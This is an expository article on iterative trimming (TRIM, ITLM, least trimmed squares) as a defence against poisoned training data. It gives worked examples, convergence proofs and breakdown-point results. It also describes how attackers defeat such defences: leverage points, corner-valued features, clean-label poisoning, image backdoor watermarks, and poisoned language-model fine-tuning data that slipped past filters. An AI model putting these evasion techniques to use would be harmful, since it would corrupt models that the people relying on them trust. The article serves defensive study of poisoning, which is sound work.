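# Iterative trimming of outlier training examples, and why it is hard to apply to online data streams

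## Corrupted training data and the idea of cleaning it first

Iterative trimming is a method for fitting a model to data when some of the data is corrupt and nobody knows which part. It fits the model, drops the examples that the model fits worst, fits again on the rest, and repeats. Two papers brought the idea into research on attacks against training data. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced TRIM, a version for linear regression. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) proposed ITLM, a more general version that also covers neural networks. Both start from a complete dataset, so they are much harder to apply to the many systems, such as spam filters and malware detectors, that learn from examples as they arrive.

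### How a few examples can move a model

Training a model means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so as to make a loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the model's predictions miss. In linear regression the prediction for an input $x$ is $f(x,\theta) = w^\top x + b$, where the parameters $\theta$ consist of the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Jagielski and colleagues use the standard loss

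$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i,\theta) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded value for example $i$, and $f(x_i,\theta) - y_i$ is the residual. The last term penalises large weights, which helps the model predict well on new data.

Because the residuals are squared, one large miss can outweigh many small ones. Suppose a model learns the price of a kilogram of apples from ten receipts, each for one kilogram at 2 euros. The best fit is 2.00. If somebody adds a false receipt for 12 euros, the best fit rises to 32/11, or about 2.91, which is wrong for every genuine receipt. The residuals are about 0.91 in size for each genuine receipt and 9.09 for the false one, so in this case the false receipt is easy to spot.

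The same thing happens in realistic data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) studied a dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner Warfarin. Its 59 contributors had each supplied about 1.7% of the records. When the researchers added 2% malicious records, roughly one contributor's worth, the median error of seven regression models rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the share of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by about 21%. The error of one of the seven, Huber regression, rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Its loss gives less weight to large residuals, so the choice of training procedure matters as well as the data.

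Classifiers, which predict a category instead of a number, have the same weakness. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) gives a two-dimensional illustration with 50 training examples, in which adding a single point significantly moved the boundary between two classes.

### Mislabelled, poisoned, outlying or just difficult

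Four kinds of example are easy to confuse, partly because one example can be of several kinds at once.

A **mislabelled example**, such as a photograph of a car labelled "airplane", has the wrong label, usually by accident. Shen and Sanghavi report that a neural network's accuracy drops from over 90% to about 70% when 30% of the car images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, are labelled "airplane" and the other classes have similar errors. Such errors also occur naturally in well-known datasets. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found 150 images out of 10,000 whose official label no annotator picked as matching the picture.

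A **poisoned example** is one that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. Paudice and colleagues give the case of spam written with words that normally appear in legitimate mail. A filter retrained on this spam starts blocking legitimate messages. A poisoned example can have a correct label, as this spam does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this clean-label poisoning and points to malware detection, where attackers can submit files but anti-virus tools assign the labels.

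An **outlier** is an example that lies far from the rest of the data or fits the model badly, whether or not it does any harm. For example, a genuine receipt for 9 euros from an airport shop is an outlier among the apple prices.

A **rare or difficult example** is correct but hard to learn. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) shows two correctly labelled pictures of dogs, one with low training loss and one with high. High loss can have different causes, and *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) distinguishes rare examples, which come from groups that appear only a handful of times in the dataset, from complex ones, which need a more flexible model or more data than the rest.

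In a sparse region of the data, a correctly labelled exception and a labelling error can look identical. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) describes the difficulty when there are only a few neighbouring examples, from two different classes. Deleting all the ambiguous examples is a poor solution because, according to the same survey, correctly labelled exceptions account for the last few percentage points of accuracy in the best classifiers and carry much of the information about under-represented groups.

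The airport receipt is an outlier but isn't poisoned. Poisoned receipts can also look normal. Suppose the ten honest prices had ranged from 1 to 3 euros, still averaging 2. Five false receipts at 3 euros would raise the fitted price to 2.33 without falling outside the honest range. To avoid standing out, the attacker needs more false receipts and achieves a smaller shift than with extreme prices.

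*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, gives the usual rationale for removing outliers, which is that poisoned examples must differ from the rest to affect training. This is true of the poisoned examples as a group, but not necessarily of each one. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that carefully coordinated points can each pass as normal and need not have a high loss.

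How well filtering works depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Paudice and colleagues tested attacks designed only to do as much damage as possible. On a spam dataset, adding 40 poisoned examples to 200 clean ones raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and a filter based on distance to neighbouring examples brought it back to 11.4%. Simple label flips did less damage to an undefended model but were much harder to detect.

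*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested anomaly detectors and quality checks on language-model training data that mixed 100 poisoned examples, written to resemble ordinary ones, into 5,040 benign examples of mathematical instruction. Most of the filters caught none of the poisoned examples. The best missed more than half, with an F1 score of 0.378 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1). The results show how well poison can blend in, but they don't show how iterative trimming would have performed, because none of the filters used it.

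### How much is corrupt, and how much to keep

The **contamination rate**, ε, is the corrupted share of the whole training set. The **kept fraction**, q, is the share of the training set that trimming retains in each round. Ideally, q = 1 − ε. With one false receipt among eleven, ε is 1/11, or about 9%, so the ideal q is 10/11. But Müller and colleagues point out that a defender does not normally know ε, which may well be zero.

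The two symbols keep these meanings from here on. The papers use other letters, and several report poisoned examples as a percentage of the clean examples instead of all examples. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), for example, does this, so its "30%" is a contamination rate of 23%. The difference hardly matters for small amounts, since 3% becomes 2.9%.

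| Source | Symbol in the paper | What it counts | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | α | poisoned per clean example | ε = α/(1+α) |
| Steinhardt and colleagues; Koh and colleagues | ε | poisoned per clean example | divide by 1 + the paper's value |
| Shen and Sanghavi | α | share kept in each round | q = α |
| Shen and Sanghavi | α* | clean share of the dataset | ε = 1 − α* |

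### Cleaning the data or changing the training

A **preprocessing defence**, often called data sanitisation, cleans a complete dataset before the final model trains on it. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, this requires access to the data but not the ability to change the learning algorithm. Robust training, of which Huber regression is a simple example, instead changes the algorithm to reduce the influence of bad examples, so only someone who controls the training can use it.

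Iterative trimming can be described as either a way of training or a way of cleaning data, because when the loop stops it has produced both a set of examples and a model fitted to that set, and the user can keep either one. In Jagielski and colleagues' pseudocode, TRIM returns θ, the parameters of the fitted model. Müller and colleagues restate the same loop but have it return the best-fitted points as a "cleaned" dataset, on which they then train a regressor.

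Surveys tend to classify these methods as the original papers do. NIST lists trimmed losses, which are computed over only the best-fitted examples, under robust training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts Shen and Sanghavi's method as a training-time defence, and Paudice and colleagues' filter as one that acts before training. On either reading, the defender has to compare all the examples with one another in each round and must therefore have them all available, which matters more for a data stream than the classification does.

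### Filters that judge each example once

A **one-pass filter** is a simpler defence that doesn't need repeated fitting. It scores each example by how unusual it looks, accepts the example if the score is below a threshold τ, and does not revisit the decision. Two standard scores for data with a positive and a negative class come from Steinhardt and colleagues. Both use the class centres $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the average positions of the examples in each class.

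The **sphere filter** measures the distance from an example $x$ with label $y$ to the centre of its own class:

$$s_{\text{sphere}}(x,y) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2.$$

The **slab filter** looks only at distance along the line that joins the two centres:

$$s_{\text{slab}}(x,y) = \left|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y)\right|.$$

Koh and colleagues explain that the sphere score treats all directions alike, while the slab score considers only the direction between the classes. For example, suppose the positive centre is at (2, 0), the negative centre is at (−2, 0), and two examples have positive labels. The first, at (2, 5), is far from its centre but no nearer to the negative side, so its sphere score is 5 and its slab score is 0. The second, at (−1, 0), is close to the negative centre, as an example with a flipped label might be. Its sphere score is only 3, but its slab score is 12 (a distance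 of 3 multiplied by the gap of 4 between the centres). With thresholds of 4 for the sphere and 8 for the slab, the sphere filter rejects only the first example and the slab filter rejects only the second.

An attacker can shift the centres if the defender computes them from the contaminated data. Steinhardt and colleagues measured the effect on a task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, at a contamination rate of 23%. With the true centres, the test error had an approximate upper bound of 7% under any attack. When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%. Paudice and colleagues therefore fit their detectors on a small reference set of examples checked by hand. They warn that an attacker who can corrupt that set can poison the detector as well.

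### Batches and streams

In **batch learning**, the whole training set is available before training begins. *Online Learning, Stability, and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2011) defines a batch learner as a function from a training set to a model, typically one that gives the same result regardless of the order of the examples. A **data stream** is a sequence of training examples that update the model as they arrive. An **online learner** computes each new model from the previous one and the newest example in the stream. Some online learners also store past examples, but the basic kind keeps only its current parameters.

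The usual example is **online gradient descent**. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, write its update as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the loss on the current example $(x_t, y_t)$ rises fastest, so the learner steps the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the step size. Hsu, Karampatziakis and Langford (2011), in *Parallel Online Learning*, note that neural-network researchers often call this procedure stochastic gradient descent. The name can mislead here because ITLM also takes gradient steps within each round, but on a stored dataset that it can revisit.

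For an online learner, the damage from a poisoned example depends on when it arrives as well as on what it contains. In the apple receipts example, suppose the learner starts at the correct price of 2.00, with squared loss and η = 0.05. The false receipt for 12 euros moves the estimate to 3.00 in one step. Each honest receipt at 2 euros then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after ten of them the estimate is still about 2.35. If the false receipt comes last instead, the estimate ends at 3.00. The batch fit is 2.91 in either order.

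A one-pass filter is easy to add to such a learner. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the defender computes the class centres from a clean initial dataset and scores each example as it arrives, and the model updates only on examples that pass. TRIM cannot decide whether to accept a single arriving example because it takes the full training set as input. Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless opened their paper with an online case, in which threat detectors update on new reports from public platforms where attackers can also submit reports.

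## How iterative trimming works

Iterative trimming fits a model to a subset of the training examples, rather than to all of them as ordinary training does. The user fixes the size of the subset in advance, and the procedure searches jointly for the examples to include and the parameters that fit them best.

### The trimmed loss

Suppose there are $n$ examples in all and the kept fraction is $q$. The subset then has $h = \lfloor qn \rfloor$ examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss of example $i$ under parameters $\theta$, the objective is

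$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{S:\,|S|=h}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta).$$

For any fixed θ, the subset $S$ with the lowest total loss consists of the $h$ examples with the lowest individual losses. That total is the **trimmed loss** at θ. For the eleven apple receipts and $h = 10$, the trimmed loss is 0 at a price of 2.00 and about 8.26 at 2.91, the price that best fits all eleven receipts.

The defender starts without knowing the right parameters or the right subset. Knowing either would make the other easy to find, since a single sort finds the subset once the parameters are known, and ordinary training on the subset finds the parameters.

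In TRIM, Jagielski and colleagues add the usual penalty on large model weights to this objective. The penalty is the same whichever examples are in the subset, so it affects the refitting but not the ranking. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, with a fixed total weight, so that an example can count partially instead of being either kept or dropped. The best weights are still 0 and 1, and sorting still finds them, because moving weight from a badly fitted example to a better fitted one always lowers the loss.

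### Why not try every subset?

The obvious exact method is to fit a model to every subset of size $h$ and keep the best one. There are only eleven subsets for eleven receipts with $h = 10$, but about $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ for 100 examples with $h = 80$.

For linear regression, exact algorithms can skip most subsets, because most can never be the best-fitted $h$ examples under any choice of parameters. *A practical approximation algorithm for the LTS estimator* (Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2016) cites an exact method whose running time grows as $n^{d+1}$ for $d \geq 3$ parameters. This is far faster than trying every subset, but with 1,000 examples and three parameters it still takes roughly $10^{12}$ operations.

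Exact methods have improved recently. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) note in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method is efficient in every case, and that earlier solvers like theirs could handle roughly 100 examples and 10 features. On synthetic data with 5,000 examples and 20 features, their solver took one minute to find an answer provably within 1% of the optimum, which no competing method did within an hour.

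Their version of the problem differs slightly from the one above. Instead of fixing how many examples to drop, it charges a fixed price μ for each one. This amounts to capping the loss of every example:

$$\min\left\{\tfrac{1}{2}r^2,\ \mu\right\},$$

where $r$ is the residual. An example drops out once its residual exceeds $\sqrt{2\mu}$ in size. The solver is for linear regression with few features, and it doesn't help with neural networks, for which even ordinary training comes with no guarantee of finding the best fit. Most users therefore settle for an approximate method.

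### Least trimmed squares

The trimmed loss is much older than research on poisoning. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) defined the **least trimmed squares** (LTS) estimator as the parameters that minimise the sum of the $h$ smallest squared residuals, which is the trimmed loss with squared error. The paper was mainly about a different estimator, which minimises the median of the squared residuals. The error of that estimator shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many examples. LTS needs only four times as many, because its error shrinks at the standard rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

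The same paper shows why it isn't enough to fit once and delete the largest residuals. Rousseeuw generated 30 good points close to the line $y = x + 2$ and added a cluster of 20 bad points centred on (7, 2). Ordinary least squares gave a slope of −0.47, which has the wrong sign, and the largest residuals belonged to good points. The bad points had pulled the line so close to themselves that they no longer stood out, an effect statisticians call masking. The median-based estimator gave a slope of 0.97 and a constant of 2.09.

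The usual approximate method for LTS is FAST-LTS, which Rousseeuw and Van Driessen published in 2006. Its main component is the **concentration step**, or C-step. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) describes a step that starts from any fit, takes the $h$ examples with the smallest absolute residuals, and applies least squares to them. The step can then start again from the new fit.

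Iterative trimming repeats this step. The later papers vary the model, the starting point and the amount of refitting, and give the loop new names. For instance, *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Distributions via Iterative Trimming* (2020) calls the linear regression version Iterative Trimmed Squares Minimization.

### TRIM line by line

TRIM takes as input the full dataset and the number of poisoned examples in it. Subtracting that number from the size of the dataset gives $h$, the number of clean examples, which the paper calls $n$. The algorithm then runs as follows.

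1. Draw a random subset of $h$ examples and fit the model to it.
2. Compute the residual of every example in the dataset, including those outside the current subset.
3. Keep the $h$ examples with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the model on them and record the loss.
5. If the loss equals that of the previous round, stop and return the parameters. Otherwise go back to line 2.

TRIM is designed for a defender who knows the number of poisoned examples, or at least an upper bound on it. Choosing $q$ without that knowledge is a separate problem. Running time is another, although Jagielski and colleagues report that the loop never needed more than a few dozen rounds in their experiments.

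A small example shows the loop at work. The model is $y = wx$, with a single parameter $w$ and no constant, so the least-squares fit is

$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}.$$

The clean points are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), which all lie on the line $y = wx$ with $w = 1$. An attacker adds one poisoned point at (6, 0), and the defender keeps four of the five points. To keep the arithmetic simple, the first fit uses all five points instead of a random subset, which gives $w = 30/66$, or 0.455. The clean points then have residuals between 0.55 and 2.18 in size. The poisoned point has the largest residual, 2.73, so the defender drops it. Refitting on the other four gives $w = 1$, and another round keeps the same four points.

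### Why the loop stops

If each refit finds the exact minimum, the trimmed loss can never go up. To see this, let $\theta_t$ be the current parameters and $S_t$ the $h$ best-fitted examples under them. Let $\theta_{t+1}$ be the best fit to $S_t$, and $S_{t+1}$ the best-fitted examples under $\theta_{t+1}$. Then

$$\sum_{i\in S_{t+1}}\ell_i(\theta_{t+1})\;\le\;\sum_{i\in S_t}\ell_i(\theta_{t+1})\;\le\;\sum_{i\in S_t}\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

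The right-hand inequality holds because $\theta_{t+1}$ is the best fit to $S_t$, so it fits $S_t$ at least as well as $\theta_t$ does. The left-hand inequality holds because $S_{t+1}$ is the subset with the lowest loss under $\theta_{t+1}$. The left end of the chain is the trimmed loss after the round, and the right end is the trimmed loss before it. TRIM's penalty term doesn't affect the argument, since it can be added to all three sums.

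There are finitely many subsets of size $h$, and each has one minimum loss. Once the loss has fallen, the loop can't return to an earlier subset, because the loss would have to rise again. So the loss must eventually stay the same from one round to the next, and TRIM then stops.

The argument proves that the loop stops, but the result may still be poor. The final parameters are the best for the final subset, and that subset is the best for those parameters, but a different pair may have a much lower trimmed loss. The final pair is a **local minimum**, and the pair with the lowest trimmed loss of all is the global minimum. Jagielski and colleagues prove that TRIM stops, but they state that it finds only a local minimum, and their accuracy guarantee applies to the global one.

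### Six points and a wrong answer

Suppose the attacker adds a second poisoned point, also at (6, 0). Two of the six points are now poisoned, and the defender keeps four. This is the ideal fraction to keep, so the results that follow are not due to a bad choice of $q$.

The fit to all six points is $w = 30/102$, or 0.294. The table gives the size of each residual under this fit and under the next one.

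| Point | Residual at w = 0.294 | Kept? | Residual at w = 0.065 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | yes | 0.94 | yes |
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | yes | 1.87 | yes |
| (3, 3) | 2.12 | no | 2.81 | no |
| (4, 4) | 2.82 | no | 3.74 | no |
| (6, 0), twice | 1.76 each | yes | 0.39 each | yes |

Together, the two poisoned points have pulled the line so far down that (3, 3) and (4, 4) now fit worse than the poisoned points do. So the procedure drops these two clean points, which carry the most information about the slope. Refitting on the remaining four points gives $w = 5/77$, or about 0.065, and the poisoned points fit better than before. The next ranking selects the same four points, so the loop stops.

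The trimmed loss fell from 8.72 to 4.68 and then stayed there, which is consistent with the proof. But the loop never reached the solution at $w = 1$, where the four clean points have a trimmed loss of 0.

If the procedure starts instead from (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and one of the poisoned points, the first fit is $w = 29/65$, or 0.446. The residual is then 2.22 for (4, 4) and 2.68 for each poisoned point. The four clean points have the smallest residuals, so the procedure keeps them and arrives at $w = 1$.

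The point (1, 1) was not in the starting subset, but TRIM was able to add it at the first ranking because line 2 ranks the whole dataset in every round. A dropped example can return later if the model has changed enough to fit it. A procedure that permanently deleted examples could lose a clean point because of one bad early fit.

The two starts lead to different results because their first fits fall on opposite sides of $w = 0.4$. If the first fit is above 0.4, the clean points have the four smallest residuals and the loop finds the right answer, $w = 1$. If it is between 0 and 0.4, at least one poisoned point has a smaller residual than the clean point (4, 4), and the loop ends at $w = 0.065$. As a function of $w$, the trimmed loss has a local minimum at 0.065 and a lower minimum at 1, separated by a peak of 10.8 at 0.4.

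### Random restarts

The standard remedy is to run the loop from many random starting points and keep the result with the lowest trimmed loss. In the example, a defender who saw trimmed losses of 4.68 and 0 could choose the result with a loss of 0 without knowing which points were clean.

Of the 15 ways to choose four of the six points as a start, 5 lead to $w = 1$, so a single random start fails two times in three. Three independent starts all fail about 30% of the time, and ten all fail about 2% of the time.

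Smaller starting subsets work better. FAST-LTS draws only as many points as it needs to determine a fit, then takes the $h$ points closest to that fit as its first subset. Hubert and colleagues explain that a very small subset is much more likely to contain no outliers than one of size $h$. In the example, one point determines $w$, and any of the four clean points gives $w = 1$. A random start therefore succeeds two times in three instead of one in three, and three random starts all fail less than 4% of the time.

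If 75 of 100 examples are clean, a random subset of three is all clean about 42% of the time, while a random subset of 75 is all clean about once in $10^{23}$ draws. TRIM starts with a random subset of the larger size, which nearly always contains poisoned examples at close to the rate of the full dataset, and relies on later rounds to remove them.

According to Mount and colleagues, FAST-LTS also saves computation by applying a few concentration steps to each start, then continuing only the handful of fits with the lowest trimmed loss until they stop changing. By default, the Python package robpy uses 500 starting subsets, applies two concentration steps to each, and carries forward ten fits.

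Whether 500 starts are enough depends mainly on the number of parameters. If a share $q$ of the examples is clean and a fit needs $d$ of them, the probability that a start is entirely clean is about $q^d$. With 80% clean data and 20 parameters, this is 1.2%, so about 400 starts give a 99% chance of at least one clean start. With 100 parameters, the same chance requires more than 20 billion starts. These figures somewhat overstate the number needed, because a start doesn't have to be perfectly clean, as the one with $w = 0.446$ shows. However, more starts may be needed because, as Mount and colleagues point out, even a clean start can give a poor fit if its points lie too close together to determine the parameters reliably.

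Reports disagree on how often this matters in practice. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* found that a random start typically gave near-optimal solutions in its tests, while Meng and colleagues warn that methods such as FAST-LTS can end far from the optimum. Both can be true because the outcome depends on the data, and an attacker who knows the defence has reason to make the data difficult.

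Restarts also can't help when the global minimum is wrong. The clean points in the example lie exactly on a line, so no other subset can have a lower trimmed loss. Real data is noisy, and a subset that includes some well-placed poisoned examples can have a lower trimmed loss than the clean subset. In that case, a more thorough search makes the defender more likely to find the poisoned subset.

### Extreme feature values

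When the loop started from a fit to all the data, it took two poisoned points at $x = 6$ to mislead it, but one is enough if it lies further out. With a single poisoned point at (10, 0) and four of the five points kept, the first fit is $w = 30/130$, or 0.231. The poisoned point then has a residual of 2.31 and (4, 4) has a residual of 3.08, so the loop drops (4, 4), refits, and settles at $w = 0.123$ with a trimmed loss of 12.28.

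After the first fit, a poisoned point at $(x, 0)$ has a residual of $30x/(30+x^2)$, and the clean point (4, 4) has a residual of $4x^2/(30+x^2)$. The poisoned point has the larger residual only if $x$ is below 7.5, so beyond that the loop drops a clean point first. Moving the poisoned point even further out shrinks its residual, which is less than 1 at $x = 30$.

An extreme recorded value at an ordinary $x$ is much less dangerous. If the poisoned point is at (1, −100) instead, the first fit is badly wrong, with $w = -2.26$. But the poisoned point has a residual of 97.7, and no clean point has a residual above 13.1, so the loop drops the poisoned point and recovers $w = 1$ in one round.

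This happens because a small change in $w$ moves the prediction at $x = 10$ ten times as far as the prediction at $x = 1$. Least squares can therefore tilt the line to reduce a large miss at $x = 10$ while changing the predictions at small $x$ much less. Statisticians call examples with outlying feature values **leverage points**. Hubert and colleagues distinguish good leverage points, which follow the pattern of the majority, from bad ones, which don't. A genuine point at (10, 10) would be a good leverage point and help determine the slope.

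Restarts help here too. In the example with (10, 0), starting from any of the four clean points gives $w = 1$ and exposes the poisoned point, which then has a residual of 10. Another remedy is to filter the examples by their features before fitting. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) first removes examples until the remaining feature values have roughly the same spread in every direction, then runs a robust regression such as least trimmed squares. Earlier guarantees for least trimmed squares assumed that only the recorded values were corrupt. Filtering first extends them to corrupt features as well, provided that the clean features have a known and reasonably regular distribution.

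A filter on features ignores the recorded value. It treats (10, 10) and (10, 0) the same, so it may discard good leverage points along with bad ones. Simple range checks are weaker still. Jagielski and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and restrict the attacker to the same range. They found that the most effective poisoned points lie near the corners of this space, where the features take their minimum or maximum values, so one of their attacks rounds feature values to the corners. Each value is then legitimate by itself, and only the combination is unusual.

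### ITLM and neural networks

ITLM has the same two steps, but Shen and Sanghavi leave more of the details open. It takes the dataset, the fraction $q$ to keep and the number of rounds $T$. Optionally, it first fits the model to all the examples. Each round then selects the fraction $q$ of the whole dataset with the lowest current loss and updates the model on that selection. After $T$ rounds, it returns the parameters. Unlike TRIM, it doesn't check whether the loss has stopped changing.

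For linear regression, the update can be an exact refit, which makes the procedure almost identical to TRIM. A neural network has no formula for its best fit, so the update is a series of gradient steps, each on a small random batch of the selected examples. Shen and Sanghavi tried both one step per round and many, and the two did about equally well on synthetic linear data. For neural networks they chose many steps, reasoning that a group of bad examples can more easily spoil one gradient step than a full training run.

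They make two further changes for neural networks. One is **early stopping**, which means ending the training in a round before the network has fitted its examples as closely as it can. A large network can eventually memorise even wrongly labelled examples, which then have a low loss. Early in training, however, the networks in their experiments were more accurate on clean examples than on corrupt ones, so ranking the examples at that point separates the two better. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, they ran four short rounds to clean the data and then four with full training.

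Early stopping mattered most in a test with backdoors, where the attacker adds a small watermark to some training images so that the network learns to assign any watermarked image to a chosen class. After ordinary training, the network assigned 96% to 98% of watermarked test images to the attacker's class. Four short rounds and one full round, with $q = 0.98$, cut this to between 0.1% and 1.3%, but the defence performed poorly without early stopping.

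The other change is **re-initialisation**. Each round starts by resetting the network's weights to random values, so that it doesn't get stuck in a bad local minimum. A random restart in FAST-LTS, by contrast, starts from a new subset, and the user compares the final losses of several complete runs. Because re-initialisation retrains on the current subset, it can fix poor weights but not a poor selection. It would make no difference in the six-point example, because least squares has only one best fit to (1, 1), (2, 2) and the two poisoned points, and the loop would keep returning $w = 0.065$.

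These changes also remove the guarantee that the trimmed loss never rises. That guarantee requires each new model to fit the selected examples at least as well as the previous one, and a network that starts from random weights and stops training early may well fit them worse. Fixing the number of rounds is therefore necessary in practice, as well as simpler.

Repeating the trimming is still worthwhile when the data is badly corrupted. Shen and Sanghavi trained a small network on a reduced version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 40% of the labels systematically wrong. Ordinary training reached 66.7% accuracy. One round of trimming raised it to 74.3% and five rounds to 85.0%, compared with 92.4% for a network trained on only the clean examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, trimming helped little. Ordinary training reached 92.4%, and both one round and five rounds gave about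 92.7%.

Progress can be uneven between rounds. In another experiment, the researchers trained an image generator on a mixture of 70% faces and 30% unrelated objects. They ranked the images by the loss of the discriminator, the part of the system that learns to recognise real training images. Their measure of how well the procedure recovered the clean images rose from 75.6% after the first round to 86.6% after the third, fell to 82.2% after the fourth and reached 94.0% after the fifth.

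## What has been proved about trimming, and under which assumptions

Some results on the accuracy of trimming apply to the exact minimiser of the trimmed loss, which the loop may never find, and others apply to the loop itself. Most assume that the attacker can falsify the labels, meaning the recorded values $y$, but not the features $x$.

### The breakdown point

The **breakdown point** of a method is the smallest share of the examples that an attacker must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Zuo (2022), in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, gives the formal definition

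$$\min_{1\le m\le n}\left\{\frac{m}{n}\;:\;\sup_{Z_m}\big\lVert \hat\theta(Z_m)-\hat\theta(Z)\big\rVert=\infty\right\}.$$

Here $Z$ is the original dataset of $n$ examples, $Z_m$ is any dataset that differs from it in $m$ examples, and $\hat\theta$ is the estimate. Ordinary least squares has a breakdown point of 1/n, the lowest possible, because a single false receipt with a high enough price can raise the fitted price without limit. Minimising absolute residuals instead of squared ones gives the same breakdown point in regression. Meng and colleagues point out that ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, is still sensitive to outliers.

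Least trimmed squares does much better. It leaves out $n-h$ examples, so if at most $n-h$ are bad, the $h$ it keeps can all be clean. With one more bad example, every subset of size $h$ contains at least one bad example. *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (2013) proves that the breakdown point of a penalised version is at least $(n-h+1)/n$. Keeping 75% of the data is a typical choice, and according to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026), it withstands up to 25% outlying cases.

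Keeping fewer examples raises the breakdown point, but only to about one half. For a model with $d$ parameters, Zuo gives the best choice as $h=\lfloor n/2\rfloor+\lfloor (d+1)/2\rfloor$, with a breakdown point of

$$\frac{\lfloor (n-d)/2\rfloor+1}{n}.$$

With 100 examples and three parameters, this means keeping 52 examples, which gives a breakdown point of 49%. This is the highest breakdown point possible for any method with the natural property that adding a linear trend to the labels adds the same trend to the fit.

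Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) explain the limit in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*. An attacker who controls half of the labels can choose a rival model and rewrite those labels to fit it exactly. If an attacker changes five of ten apple receipts from 2 euros to 5 euros, no one can tell from the receipts alone which price is genuine.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that outliers can't do unlimited damage to an estimate. An estimated slope of −40 where the true slope is 1 doesn't count as breakdown if an attacker can push it no further. The guarantee also applies only to the exact minimiser. In an example from Zuo, two of seven points are outliers, which least trimmed squares should withstand, but the standard function for it in the statistics language R returned the same line as ordinary least squares.

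### TRIM's two theorems

Jagielski and colleagues prove in their first theorem that TRIM stops. The only limit they prove on the number of rounds is the number of possible subsets.

The second theorem is about accuracy. Let $n$ now be the number of clean examples and $r$ the number of poisoned examples per clean one, so that the dataset has $(1+r)n$ examples and TRIM keeps $n$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters with the lowest trimmed loss of all, and $\theta^\star$ the parameters that ordinary training would find on the clean data alone. Then, if $r<1$, some set $D'$ of $(1-r)n$ clean examples satisfies

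$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-r}\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{clean}},\theta^\star),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, including any penalty. At $r=0.2$, a contamination rate of about 17%, the factor is 1.25. In terms of ε it equals $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

The proof has two steps:

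1. The $n$ clean examples are themselves one of the subsets that the search considers. The lowest trimmed loss therefore can't exceed the loss of $\theta^\star$ on the clean data.
2. At most $rn$ of the $n$ kept examples are poisoned, so at least $(1-r)n$ are clean. Their squared residuals add up to no more than the total for all the kept examples. Dividing by $(1-r)n$ instead of $n$ gives the factor $1/(1-r)$.

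The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the data or how the attacker chose the poison, and it covers corrupt features as well as false labels. The theorem is unusually general, but it has two serious gaps.

TRIM is not guaranteed to find $\hat\theta$. In the earlier six-point example, $r$ is 0.5 and the clean loss is 0, so the theorem implies that $\hat\theta$ fits at least two clean points perfectly. But from a bad start, TRIM ended at $w=0.065$, where even the two best-fitted clean points have a mean squared error of 2.19.

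The other gap is that the bound covers only some of the clean data. Suppose the model is again $y=wx$, and the clean data consists of eight points at (0, 0) and one each at (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1). The clean fit is $w=1$. An attacker adds two points at (1, −1), so $r=0.2$ and TRIM keeps ten of the twelve. Keeping the ten clean points gives a total squared error of 0.02. Keeping the eight points at the origin and the two poisoned ones gives $w=-1$ and an error of 0, so the exact minimiser has the wrong sign. The theorem still holds, because the eight clean points at the origin have zero error for any $w$.

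Jagielski and colleagues argue that when $r$ is small, the error on the covered subset should be close to the error on all the clean data. That is reasonable when every large subset is representative, but here the attacker displaced the two points that determine the slope. If the poison were at (1, −1000), the minimiser would be $w=-1000$. The breakdown point of least trimmed squares therefore also depends on the clean examples not being bunched in this way.

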